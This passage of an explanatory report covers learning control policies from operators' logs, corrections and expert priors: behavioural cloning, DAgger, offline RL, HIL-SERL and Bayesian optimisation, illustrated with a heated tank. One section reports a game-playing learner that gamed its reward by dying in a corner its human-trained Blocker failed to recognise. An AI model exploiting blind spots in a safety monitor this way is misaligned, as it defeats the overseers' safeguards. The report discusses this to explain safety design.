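Here X is the trolley's position, from 0 at the start to 60 at the target, and φ is the angle of the rope. With the rope straight, the desired speed is 0.90 at the start, about 2.0 near X = 25 and close to zero at the target. The last term damps the swing, a skill that beginners lack, by raising the desired speed when the rope angle increases and lowering it when the angle decreases.

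This controller has a goal, so a different starting position matters less. The researchers replaced the exact numbers with randomly generated curves that kept only the general shape of the rule, then changed the trolley's starting position and the rope's starting angle. The crane completed the task in 162 of 180 tests (90%), the same rate as from the original start.

Suc and Bratko show a clone that finishes in 38 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for the original recording. But that clone was the best of 180 versions that they had tuned with their own knowledge of the task, and the fastest human recording took 51 seconds. The 180 versions averaged 48 seconds, still slightly faster than the best human run. All these times come from a simulator, where dropping a container does no damage.

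In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* (2000), Suc and Bratko use an analysis of the learner's errors to suggest why the split usually beats direct cloning. Robot researchers had reached a similar conclusion in *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), where a robot arm could not swing up a pendulum by mimicking a person's movements. It succeeded when it learned the person's goal, learned from its own attempts how the pendulum behaved, and planned its own movements. For the tank, the equivalent would be to learn from the operator that a thickening batch should reach 83 °C without overshooting, and from the plant's records how steam heats the liquid.

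### How small errors compound

A direct clone is brittle partly because its own mistakes lead it away from the situations in its training data. Suppose it picks a wrong setpoint with probability e at each step, as long as the tank stays in conditions like those the operator recorded. Count one unit of cost for every step that the tank spends in a bad condition, and let a run last T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the tank somewhere that no record covers, and every remaining step goes badly. The cost then adds up as follows:

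1. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most e.
2. A mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on down to one.
3. The expected extra cost is at most e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about eT²/2.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's standard 2010 analysis gives the looser bound eT², so a run that lasts twice as long can accumulate four times as much error.

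The alternative is to train the learner on the states it reaches itself. DAgger does this by asking the operator what she would have done in those states. If the learner's error rate is e there too, and it can recover from each mistake with about one unit of added loss, then the total added loss over T steps is at most about eT.

If e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is about a week of ten-minute setpoints, the bound for cloning is 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100 bad steps a week. The bound for the second learner is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 bad steps a week, or one every ten weeks.

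These are bounds, not predictions. The tank has an ordinary controller that keeps returning the temperature to the setpoint, and the plant rejects proposals outside 76 to 86 °C, so one bad proposal is unlikely to ruin a week. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, by Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, shows mathematically that pure cloning can imitate an expert reliably if a low-level controller keeps the machine stable around the demonstrations and the learning model is powerful enough. A clone that set the steam valve directly every second would have no such controller to stabilize it, and would take 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

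Engineers usually estimate e by setting aside some of the operator's records and checking the clone against them. This doesn't show how the clone performs in states that she never let the tank reach. Collecting more records helps, but Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, note that a finite dataset can hardly cover every state in a complex task. Sammut describes one remedy, in which a researcher named Arentz added random disturbances such as turbulence while people flew the flight simulator. The recordings then included recoveries, and the clones coped better with changed conditions. Engineers at a chemical plant can do this on a simulator but will be reluctant to upset a live tank for training data.

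### What plant logs leave out

The crane volunteers who worked from instruments could see exactly the six numbers that the simulator recorded. Camacho and Brazdil switched off the scenery in their flight simulator so that the pilot was less able to rely on information missing from the log. A plant log is much less complete, because it lacks whatever the operator heard, smelled or learned from a colleague at the start of the shift.

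Consider last winter's 40 nights with cold feed. On 12 of them, the operator heard the stirrer labouring and raised the setpoint by three degrees. On the other 28, the stirrer sounded normal and she left the setpoint alone. If nothing in the log separates the two groups, the squared loss is lowest when the model proposes the average:

(12 × 3 + 28 × 0) ÷ 40 = 0.9 °C

The clone therefore adds 0.9 degrees on every cold night. That is too little for the 12 batches that needed heat, and the other 28 needed none. Recording the same data for ten more winters would only make the 0.9-degree estimate more precise.

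The result can be worse if the log contains something that accompanies the missing cue. Suppose that when the stirrer sounds heavy, the operator first opens a sampling valve to look at the liquid, and the log records that the valve is open. It opened on all 12 nights when she added heat and on none of the other 28. A model can match her perfectly by learning to add three degrees whenever the valve is open, and it will also pass a check against records from the same winter. But it will heat a normal batch when a technician opens the valve for a routine quality test, and it will do nothing about a thickening batch if nobody walks past the tank and opens the valve.

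The fix is to measure the real cue or remove the misleading signal from the model's inputs. Both require someone to know about the sound, which is a good reason to interview the operator before training on her log. A simple test would be to have her run a simulated tank for a few hours using only the logged readings. If she struggles, a clone trained on those readings probably will too.

The log also records the operator's actions but not her reasons for them. The timing of an action gives few clues to the reason, because people often act on what they expect to happen. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, conclude that there is no way of knowing which stimulus a pilot was responding to. On the February night when the operator heard the stirrer, she raised the setpoint ten minutes before the temperature reading fell, so in the log her response comes before its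 apparent cause. Some logged actions are workarounds, and a model trained to imitate the log will copy those as well.

Even the right readings may not be enough if the model receives only their current values. The two pole-balancing students said they had relied on how long a reading had been moving in one direction, which their programs couldn't take into account. Adding recent history to the state is a common remedy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a polymer-process controller that needed past data because the process responded with a delay.

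Operators leave the controls alone most of the time, so logs of their actions contain few examples of a change. In Camacho and Brazdil's recordings, there were 36 samples in which the pilot left a control alone for every one in which the pilot changed it. A model that always predicted no change would be right 97% of the time but would never make a turn. Camacho and Brazdil therefore trained on equal numbers of both kinds of sample.

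Emergencies are even rarer. Three years of ten-minute records from the tank come to about 158,000 entries, and a 40-minute emergency accounts for only four of them. Duplicating those four entries gives them more weight in training, but it doesn't show how a different emergency would unfold.

The log does not record actions the operator avoids. If she never sets 86 °C on a thick batch because the batch would burn onto the heating coil, the log contains no burnt batches and no warning against that setting. A program learning only from the log cannot distinguish an action she considers dangerous from one she has never needed.

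### Learning from results

A clone copies bad decisions along with good ones, but plant logs usually include results, such as steam use and product quality, that can help tell them apart. Sammut describes work by Leech, published in 1986, at a plant that turned uranium gas into powder and pressed it into pellets. The process was too complex for any single expert to understand. Leech used a learning program that did not copy operators. It showed that only three measured variables mattered for the yield, and it identified the control settings that kept those three in the right range. The yield improved very significantly.

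Offline reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of decisions. The AI at Yokkaichi could try actions on a simulator, but an offline learner has only a fixed record of states, actions and results. It estimates the total future score of each possible action in each state and builds a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate.

An untested action can easily have the highest estimate. The following numbers for a thick batch are invented:

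| Setpoint | Times in the log | Estimated score | Penalty | Score after penalty | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 83 °C | 400 | 104 | 1 | 103 | 104 |
| 86 °C | 0 | 112 | 30 | 82 | 60 |

The operators found that going from 80 to 83 helped. The program has no record of a burnt coil, so it extends the trend and estimates that 86 is better still. Because the policy picks the action with the highest score, it favours actions whose scores are overestimated. An ordinary learner would try 86, get a terrible result and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't try 86, so it has to penalise actions that the data don't cover. With the penalty in the table, it chooses 83. Other versions keep the policy close to what operators did, which has a similar effect.

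The penalty must be large enough to keep the AI from acting on guesses, but small enough to let it do more than repeat what operators have already done. An offline learner with a large penalty would probably have rejected the valve moves that surprised the operators at Yokkaichi, including any that saved steam.

The penalty also does not correct for missing cues. Suppose that the operator added heat only to batches that were already going wrong. Of those 12 batches, 3 failed their quality test, but all 12 might have failed without the added heat. Of the 28 batches she left alone, 1 failed. The failure rates are 25% and about 4%, so the program may wrongly estimate that adding heat makes failure more likely. Both actions appear in the log many times, so no penalty applies.

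DeepThermal, which Xianyuan Zhan and colleagues published in 2022, was an early large industrial use of the method. It adjusts combustion in coal-fired power stations, where operators have to balance the supply of coal, air and water as demand changes. The team built a simulator from the plants' historical data, then trained the AI on both the records and the simulator. Because the simulator was imperfect, they limited the AI's reliance on it and penalised simulated data that differed too much from the real data. They deployed the system at four power stations in China and reported better combustion efficiency in live tests.

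A more recent deployment has clearer measurements. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a team that again included Zhan trained a controller on limited operating data and let it run the air-cooling units of a working data centre. The team reports energy savings of 14% to 21% in the cooling system and no violations of safety or operating limits over about 2,000 hours of experiments. This is good evidence that a policy learned from past records can save energy on real equipment, but weaker evidence about safety, because with no violations in 2,000 hours the true rate could still be as high as about one every 670 hours (at 95% confidence). A server room is also a favourable case because what matters there is mostly temperature, which sensors measure well.

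Chemical plants often have less data, and more of what happens in them goes unmeasured. Bloor and colleagues call the cost of acquiring data a significant obstacle in batch processing, where a plant makes its product in separate lots and every experiment could spoil one. They suggest using existing expertise through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's goals from their actions. But in their example of a crystallisation process, the expert was a control program whose inputs were all recorded. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method would work with a human operator who also uses unrecorded cues, such as the sound of the stirrer.

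## Learning from corrections on the running machine

Operators' logs rarely contain examples of recovering from an AI's mistakes. Engineers can collect these examples by running the partly trained AI and having the operator correct it.

### Labelling the AI's own mistakes

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out as a loop. Applied to the heated tank, the steps are:

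1. The operator runs the tank, and engineers train a first policy to copy her setpoints.
2. That policy runs a simulated tank, mistakes included.
3. For every state the policy reaches, the operator records the setpoint she would have chosen.
4. The engineers add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, test the resulting policies and keep the best one.

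Suppose the first policy lets a thick batch cool to 74 °C, but the operator's own records never go below 77 °C. When asked, she says she would set 85 °C, which gives the next policy an example of what to do at 74 °C. The old records stay in the training data, so the next policy still learns from ordinary nights.

The earliest policies may be so poor that they reach states no later policy will visit, which wastes the operator's answers. Ross and colleagues therefore allow the expert's choice to take effect with probability βᵢ in round i, and the policy's choice otherwise. β starts at 1 and might then halve each round. They report that the simplest schedule, with the expert in control in the first round and the policy in all the others, often works best.

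DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. A person supplied the answers for the racing game, and a planning program, which can answer any number of questions without tiring, supplied them for Mario. DAgger's theoretical advantage over plain cloning depends on the mistakes being recoverable, like a cool batch that an operator can warm up, rather than irreversible, like a batch that has burnt onto the coil.

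### Letting the person decide when to take over

People find it hard to supply good labels while something else controls the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that drivers rely on feedback from the car. If turning the wheel has no effect, or only sometimes has one, the car seems to lag and the driver may overcorrect, which makes the recorded labels worse. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car while the expert only supplies labels is also dangerous.

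In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the policy and takes over when she judges that the situation has become unsafe. She keeps full control until she hands it back. Only her actions during the takeover are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy trained by behavioral cloning on 10,000 recorded actions and then had five rounds of further training. In the final tests, the policy trained only by behavioral cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. Few experiments in this field count safety outcomes like these, but Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little driving data for statistical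 significance.

They also used the timing of the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's "doubt", a measure of how much its group of neural networks disagreed about an action. They logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log to get the threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. A plant could use a threshold like this to help set the AI's operating envelope.

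According to a footnote in the paper, the method is unsuitable if the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger, which rules out the tank's one-second valve cycle.

### What an intervention means as data

Suppose the AI proposes 80 °C for a batch that is thickening, and the operator changes it to 83 °C. The AI can infer that 83 °C was a better choice and that something had already gone wrong before she stepped in. It can also infer, less reliably, that the proposals she left alone were acceptable. Spencer and colleagues, cited in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), describe such interaction as both explicit and implicit feedback.

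The corrected action is the most direct evidence, but it may teach the robot only how to recover. If a robot drops an object, the correction shows it how to pick the object up again but not how to avoid dropping it. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the operator therefore finishes the correction, puts everything back and demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position. Some corrections also fail. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes HG-DAgger training that keeps human corrections only from successful attempts.

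An operator's decision to intervene is useful for training even if her correction is clumsy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives the learner a negative reward when a person takes over. This trains the learner to avoid situations that lead to takeovers, and the person's own actions don't have to be close to ideal. An operator who can tell that a batch is going wrong can therefore contribute to training even if she isn't sure of the best setpoint.

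A lack of intervention is much harder to interpret than an intervention. In HG-DAgger's formal model, the person takes over whenever the system leaves a "permitted set" of states, so every uncorrected state counts as permitted. In a real control room, an operator who didn't intervene might have approved of the setpoint, failed to notice it or been busy with an alarm on another unit.

When an operator corrects the AI late, the AI can learn the opposite of what it should. Suppose a batch starts to thicken at 02:20 and the AI wrongly leaves the setpoint at 80. At 02:30 it raises the setpoint to 83, which is right but ten minutes late. The operator returns from another unit at 02:40, sees the temperature falling and takes over. A learning algorithm that penalizes the last proposal before a takeover will treat 83 as the mistake and 80 as acceptable.

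Inattention does similar damage. Suppose the AI makes 20 proposals that are bad in the same way. An attentive operator rejects 18 of them, but a tired one rejects only 5. A learner that counts unrejected proposals as acceptable will then be wrong about the other 15, or 75% of them. More data from the same operator would not correct the error. HG-DAgger is less affected because it trains the policy only on what people do during takeovers, though its doubt threshold still depends on when they take over.

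### Corrections combined with trial and error

Imitation alone gives a learner no way to find out that the operator's method is slow. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built HIL-SERL, a system that adds reinforcement learning to demonstrations and live corrections. To teach a robot arm one task, they proceed as follows:

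1. A person steers the arm for about five minutes to produce images of finished and unfinished work. A program learns to tell them apart, and its verdict serves as the reward.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. The person watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.
4. The system stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the practice data, but the robot's own actions only with the practice data. Each update draws equally from the two stores, which gives the corrections extra weight.

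The tasks included inserting memory cards into a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took six. Each policy trained with HIL-SERL then succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials, apart from the complete shelf, which Luo and colleagues tried only ten times. The policies trained by imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. The comparison is fair because, for most tasks, the imitation policies were trained using HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections.

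Corrections mattered a lot for some tasks and not at all for others. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. They also warn against long takeovers that repeatedly end in success. These make the learner overestimate how promising its situation was, presumably because it attributes the person's success to the robot's position.

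These are the developers' own results, and a perfect score in 100 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Other teams have reported lower success rates. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports an average of 81% for HIL-SERL on five tasks, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 58% on five others. Both papers use HIL-SERL as the baseline for a competing method, so their teams had less reason to tune it well. In a simulation by Ankile and colleagues, HIL-SERL reached 94% when the objects started within a narrow area and 2% when they could start almost anywhere, so the perfect scores are probably a better guide to performance at well-arranged workstations than at messy ones.

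### Learning from every attempt

The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP, a method for training larger models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models learn from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, including failed ones. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first train a program to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If the prediction falls from 100 to 80 over ten steps, the robot has progressed ten steps more than expected, so those actions have an advantage of +10. The system labels actions as positive if their advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, and the robot model learns from both kinds with the labels attached. When the robot works, its instructions include the positive label, which steers it towards the better actions.

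Amin and colleagues always give human corrections the positive label, which they call reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. But they say that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections, and that takeovers do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice for the details.

The RECAP experiments covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes for a factory. Compared with a version trained without the robot's own attempts, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success reached about 90% or more on every task except varied laundry. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 supervised ones in each of two rounds. The main comparisons don't show how much of this gain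 came from the corrections. Two of the laundry experiments used no corrections, and one of them still reached 97% on a strict test of folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking these figures. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and trained models were unavailable when its team submitted the paper, so the team later used another group's reproduction. *SimPT* (2026) reports that RECAP inserted an Ethernet cable correctly in 18 of 25 trials (72%) and that a refined version did so in 24 (96%).

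*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an ambitious successor that uses human corrections only at the start. Its developers trained an initial policy with demonstrations and HG-DAgger, then had up to 96 robots practise the same task. People reset the workspace and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of images from just before the end of the attempt. It skipped the last third of a second, partly because the failure may have happened before anyone marked it. The system then searched the successful attempts for similar moments and trained more heavily on what the robots had done in them.

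On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% as failures fell from 25 to 2 in 120 trials, on robots that had not supplied any training data. The final policies for all five tasks scored between 93.3% and 99.2%. These figures also come from the developers, but they suggest that once a robot is fairly competent, simple verdicts on its attempts can replace much of the expert correction. A plant would struggle to use this method on a single tank, where every failed attempt ruins a batch.

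HIL-SERL, RECAP and the fleet system all report success rates, and between them they also report speed, takeovers and downtime. In the espresso task, dropping a part or spilling coffee counts as a failure, the same as running out of time. The results show that corrections make robots more competent, but none of the three papers reports a rate of injuries, equipment damage or near misses, so they provide little evidence on whether corrections make robots safer.

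### People as a safeguard during training

A learner that improves by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could prevent every catastrophe during training and then hand the job to a program. The researchers used three Atari video games and counted certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic move and substituted a safe one. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over permanently.

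No catastrophes occurred in Pong and Space Invaders, where they were simple to recognise. In Road Runner, deaths still occurred, but the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed outright. The learner could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. After 16 million frames, it found that it could die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and then retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

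Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them did not work either, because learners kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, at least, this happened because they forgot the lesson once they stopped experiencing the consequences. This is a good reason to leave a plant's interlock in place even after the AI seems to have learned its limits.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

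human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

"Trial without Error" estimates how long a person must watch a learning agent and block its catastrophic actions before a program can take over the blocking. The estimate multiplies the time the person spends checking each action, the number of actions per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempted catastrophes the program needs as training examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The agent soon attempted catastrophes less often, and the number of actions per attempt rose to around 100,000. If it had started at that level, the same training would have taken about 110 days. The paper estimated that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would need at least a year.

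The tank has the same problem. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the Blocker needs 120 examples, the operator must review 120,000 proposals. At one every ten minutes, that takes more than two years, and it would take longer with a better AI because fewer of its proposals would be dangerous. The plant could collect examples faster by provoking dangerous proposals on a simulator, and Saunders and colleagues suggest something similar.

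The game experiments are now old, and robots such as those trained with HIL-SERL learn from far less practice. Later projects have automated more of the supervision. *UniIntervene* compares two additions to HIL-SERL. Adding a program that predicts failures reduced the share of time under human control from 34.3% to 24.6%, but also lowered the success rate from 81% to 77%. Adding an agent that learns when and how to intervene reduced human control to 14.6% and raised the success rate to 88%. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with automatic interventions took no longer than training with human ones on five of six tasks.

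These labour savings are real, but the comparisons leave out how many dangerous actions the automatic supervisor missed, which was the number that mattered to Saunders and colleagues. The follow-up system in *UniIntervene++* still keeps human takeover as a fallback.

### What the corrections cost

HIL-SERL needs about two hours for a typical skill, which is short by industrial standards, though someone has to watch throughout. RECAP's box assembly needed 720 supervised attempts. If each took the ten minutes that the tests allowed, that one task would require 120 hours of skilled supervision, plus the time of the people who reset the robots and judged the results. Limited training data can also leave a robot almost entirely dependent on its operator. When *BEE* (2026) gave HIL-SERL only a small amount of robot data, the operator held the controls for more than 90% of the time and the policy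 ended with a success rate of zero.

Much of an operator's time supervising a competent policy yields no corrections, because the policy rarely needs them. Ankile and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. An operator supervising 50 attempts can expect about seven failures to correct if the starting positions are random, and about 27 if they are all in the difficult quarter. Their method therefore returns to positions where the robot has recently failed and uses the remaining attempts to explore new ones. Combined with a program that learns from failures and picks among the robot's possible actions, it raised final success rates by 10 to 34 percentage points over HG-DAgger on three real tasks.

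Supervisors also disagree with each other, and are sometimes inconsistent themselves. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act partly on memory, so the same person may respond differently to the same state. On the tank, one operator might reject any setpoint above 84 °C for a thick batch while her colleague accepts 85. The AI then gets opposite feedback on the same proposal, and the intervention rate depends on who is on shift. Engineers can record who made each correction and ask the two operators to agree on a limit. They can also label data by quality. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Physical Intelligence's later π0.7 model uses information about each recorded attempt so that weaker data helps it instead of harming it.

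A falling intervention rate is the usual sign that training is working, but it depends on the supervisor as well as the AI:

intervention rate = share of proposals that are bad × share of bad proposals she catches

Suppose that 10% of the AI's proposals are bad in the first week and the operator catches 90% of them, so she intervenes on 9% of proposals. Two months later, she intervenes on 3%. If she still catches 90% of bad proposals, the AI has improved and only 3.3% of its proposals are bad. But the AI may be no better than before, and she may now catch only 30% of the bad ones. The log shows the same intervention rate in both cases, and in the second the AI is also learning from bad proposals recorded as approved. Ankile and colleagues note that operators become "increasingly passive" as the policy improves, though they don't measure how many errors people miss as a result.

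Engineers can tell the two cases apart by testing the AI without its supervisor. In each round, Ankile and colleagues run 50 attempts without allowing anyone to intervene, and count the successes. Luo and colleagues also tested their finished policies separately, so their success rates don't depend on how alert the person was during training. A plant can run such tests on a simulator, or have a second operator review a random sample of the proposals that the first operator let through.

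## Expert judgement in tuning and operating limits

Demonstrations and corrections record what an operator does. Operators may also have a good idea of which settings are worth trying and which are dangerous, and engineers can build these beliefs into a system without recording the operator. They can use them to shorten the search for the best setting and to limit what the AI may do.

### Searching with few trials

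Suppose the plant starts making a new product in the heated tank and wants the setpoint that wastes the least of it. Every trial uses up a batch, so the engineers can't try everything. Bayesian optimisation is a common method for problems like this. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the trials so far. For every setpoint, including untried ones, the model gives a predicted amount of waste and a margin of uncertainty.
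2. Score each untried setpoint by how much a trial there might improve on the best result so far.
3. Run a batch at the setpoint with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

The most common score is expected improvement. If the best batch so far wasted b per cent, and the model predicts m per cent with a standard deviation of s at some untried setpoint, then

expected improvement = s × [Z × Φ(Z) + φ(Z)], where Z = (b − m) ÷ s

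φ is the height of the standard bell curve at Z, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of Z. Suppose the best batch so far wasted 5%. At 81 °C, the model predicts 4.5% waste with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which gives a score of 0.70. At 86 °C, it predicts 6% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which gives 1.15. The program tries 86 °C next, even though the model predicts more waste there, because the greater uncertainty means a higher chance of a very good result.

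An operator who has run similar products may think this is a waste of a batch. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, let her express that opinion as a prior, a probability distribution over where the best setting lies. The program multiplies the ordinary score by the prior:

score at trial n = expected improvement × π(setting)^(β/n)

The number β expresses how confident she is. In their experiments, Hvarfner and colleagues set it to a tenth of the planned number of trials, so a plan of 50 trials gives β = 5. If the operator thinks 81 °C is nine times as likely as 86 °C to be the best setting, their weights could be 0.9 and 0.1. With the model's predictions held fixed, the scores change as follows:

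| | 81 °C | 86 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the prior | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Trial 5 (exponent 1) | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Trial 50 (exponent 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.91 |

At trial 5, her opinion decides the matter. By trial 50 it has nearly faded away, and the program chooses 86.

This fading limits the damage if the expert is wrong. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the worst-case loss with a prior is at most (highest π ÷ lowest π)^(β/n) times the loss without one. If the prior gives the operator's favourite setting nine times the weight of her least favourite, that factor is 9 at trial 5, about 1.25 at trial 50 and 1.02 at trial 500. The prior must stay above zero everywhere so that it never rules out a setting. Narrowing the search range is riskier because it can exclude the best region.

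Hvarfner and colleagues also tested priors deliberately centred on the worst part of the search space. In 100 trials on each of three test problems, the program recovered to roughly the level of a standard optimiser. With good priors, it stayed up to ten times closer to the best possible result than the standard optimiser. In one image-recognition task, it did better after four trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation after 50. But all these tasks involved mathematical functions or machine-learning models, where a bad trial wastes only computer time, and the prior in the image-recognition task came from published default values rather than from an expert.

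Because a prior's influence fades, it is also the wrong place for safety knowledge. If the operator gives 86 °C a low weight because it burns the product onto the coil, the program may well try that temperature once the prior's influence has faded. Engineers therefore need to ask her whether she considers a setting unpromising or dangerous, and set limits that exclude the dangerous ones.

### Engineers against algorithms

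The best-known comparison of expert and automatic tuning comes from Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a game in which players searched for a recipe to etch a deep, narrow hole into a film of silicon dioxide with plasma. Each recipe consisted of 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows. A simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole, and a recipe won only if all six measurements met the target.

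Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for machine time. Only about one of 35,000 random recipes met the target.

Six process engineers with PhDs played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They submitted four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings at once. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at the same time. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

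Kanarik and colleagues then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each, starting with no prior knowledge and 32 random recipes. They stopped each run once it had cost as much as the best engineer had spent. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less than the engineer. They let one unsuccessful run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

In the combined approach, the algorithms took over from the best engineer at one of five points, A to E. They received all the data from the engineer's trials up to that point and a narrower search range the engineer had chosen. The engineer then had no further input. The table shows how often each algorithm achieved a lower cost than the best engineer, both alone and after the earliest handover.

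| Type of model in the algorithm | Alone | After handover at point A |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

Later handovers worked better up to point C, where the Gaussian process version reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, just under half of what the engineer spent alone. Costs rose again for handovers after C, because the engineer's extra recipes cost more than they saved. Kanarik and colleagues conclude that people should do the rough tuning and leave the fine tuning to algorithms.

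The narrower range was valuable by itself, raising a random recipe's chance of success from 0.003% to 0.27%. By the paper's estimate, random guessing within that range would beat the engineer's cost 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did alone over the full range. Hvarfner and colleagues warn about narrowing the range, but it helped here because the engineer was right about where to look.

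The halved cost is probably not a reliable guide to savings elsewhere. It compares the median of 100 computer runs with a single run by one engineer. Kanarik and colleagues also found the best handover point only by trying all five, and they say that finding it in advance is an open problem. On the other hand, the rules put the algorithms at a disadvantage, because they submitted one recipe at a time at $2,000 each, while an engineer who submitted four at a time paid $1,250 per recipe.

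The experiment measured cost, not safety. A failed recipe cost the same whatever it might have done to a real machine. Kanarik and colleagues advise engineers to resist intervening when the algorithm makes strange-looking moves, because interventions could raise the cost. This is sensible for a simulated wafer, but an operator who sees a dangerous setpoint on a steam-heated tank should intervene.

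*EPreNet* (2026), a paper on predicting the shape of etched holes, cites the halved cost as related work but doesn't test it. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that a good prior could compete with their handover. With πBO, for example, an engineer's judgement would lose influence gradually, so nobody would have to choose when the engineer should stop.

### Recipes, hard limits and penalties

Many batch plants already have expert judgement written down in operating recipes, which list the steps of a batch and the numbers for each, such as "fill to 70%, heat to 80 °C, hold for an hour". Experts usually choose these numbers by trial and error. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) keep the steps and use reinforcement learning to choose the numbers.

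Brandner and Lucia tested this on a simulated industrial reactor that makes a polymer. The recipe had three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, which temperature to hold and how strongly the ordinary controllers should react to an error. The program chose each number when its step came up, based on the state of the reactor, and the ordinary controllers handled the rest of the control. For comparison, they trained 288 programs that controlled the feed and the heating and cooling water directly.

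Only 58 of the 288 direct programs finished all 50 test batches. The best one broke the reactor's limits in 1.54% of the recorded states and was slower than a fixed recipe with hand-tuned numbers. The recipe-based programs broke no limits in the 50 batches and finished more than an hour sooner on average than the fixed recipe.

This is a large difference, but no violations in 50 batches is compatible with violations in about 6% of batches (at 95% confidence). Brandner and Lucia modelled the recipe on the behaviour of an optimising controller, so the experiment shows the value of a good structure more clearly than that of operators' experience. They plan to test the method on real equipment.

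*Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) takes its structure from control engineering instead. It guides the learning program with an established method that corrects each batch using the errors of earlier ones, to try to avoid the hazards of random exploration.

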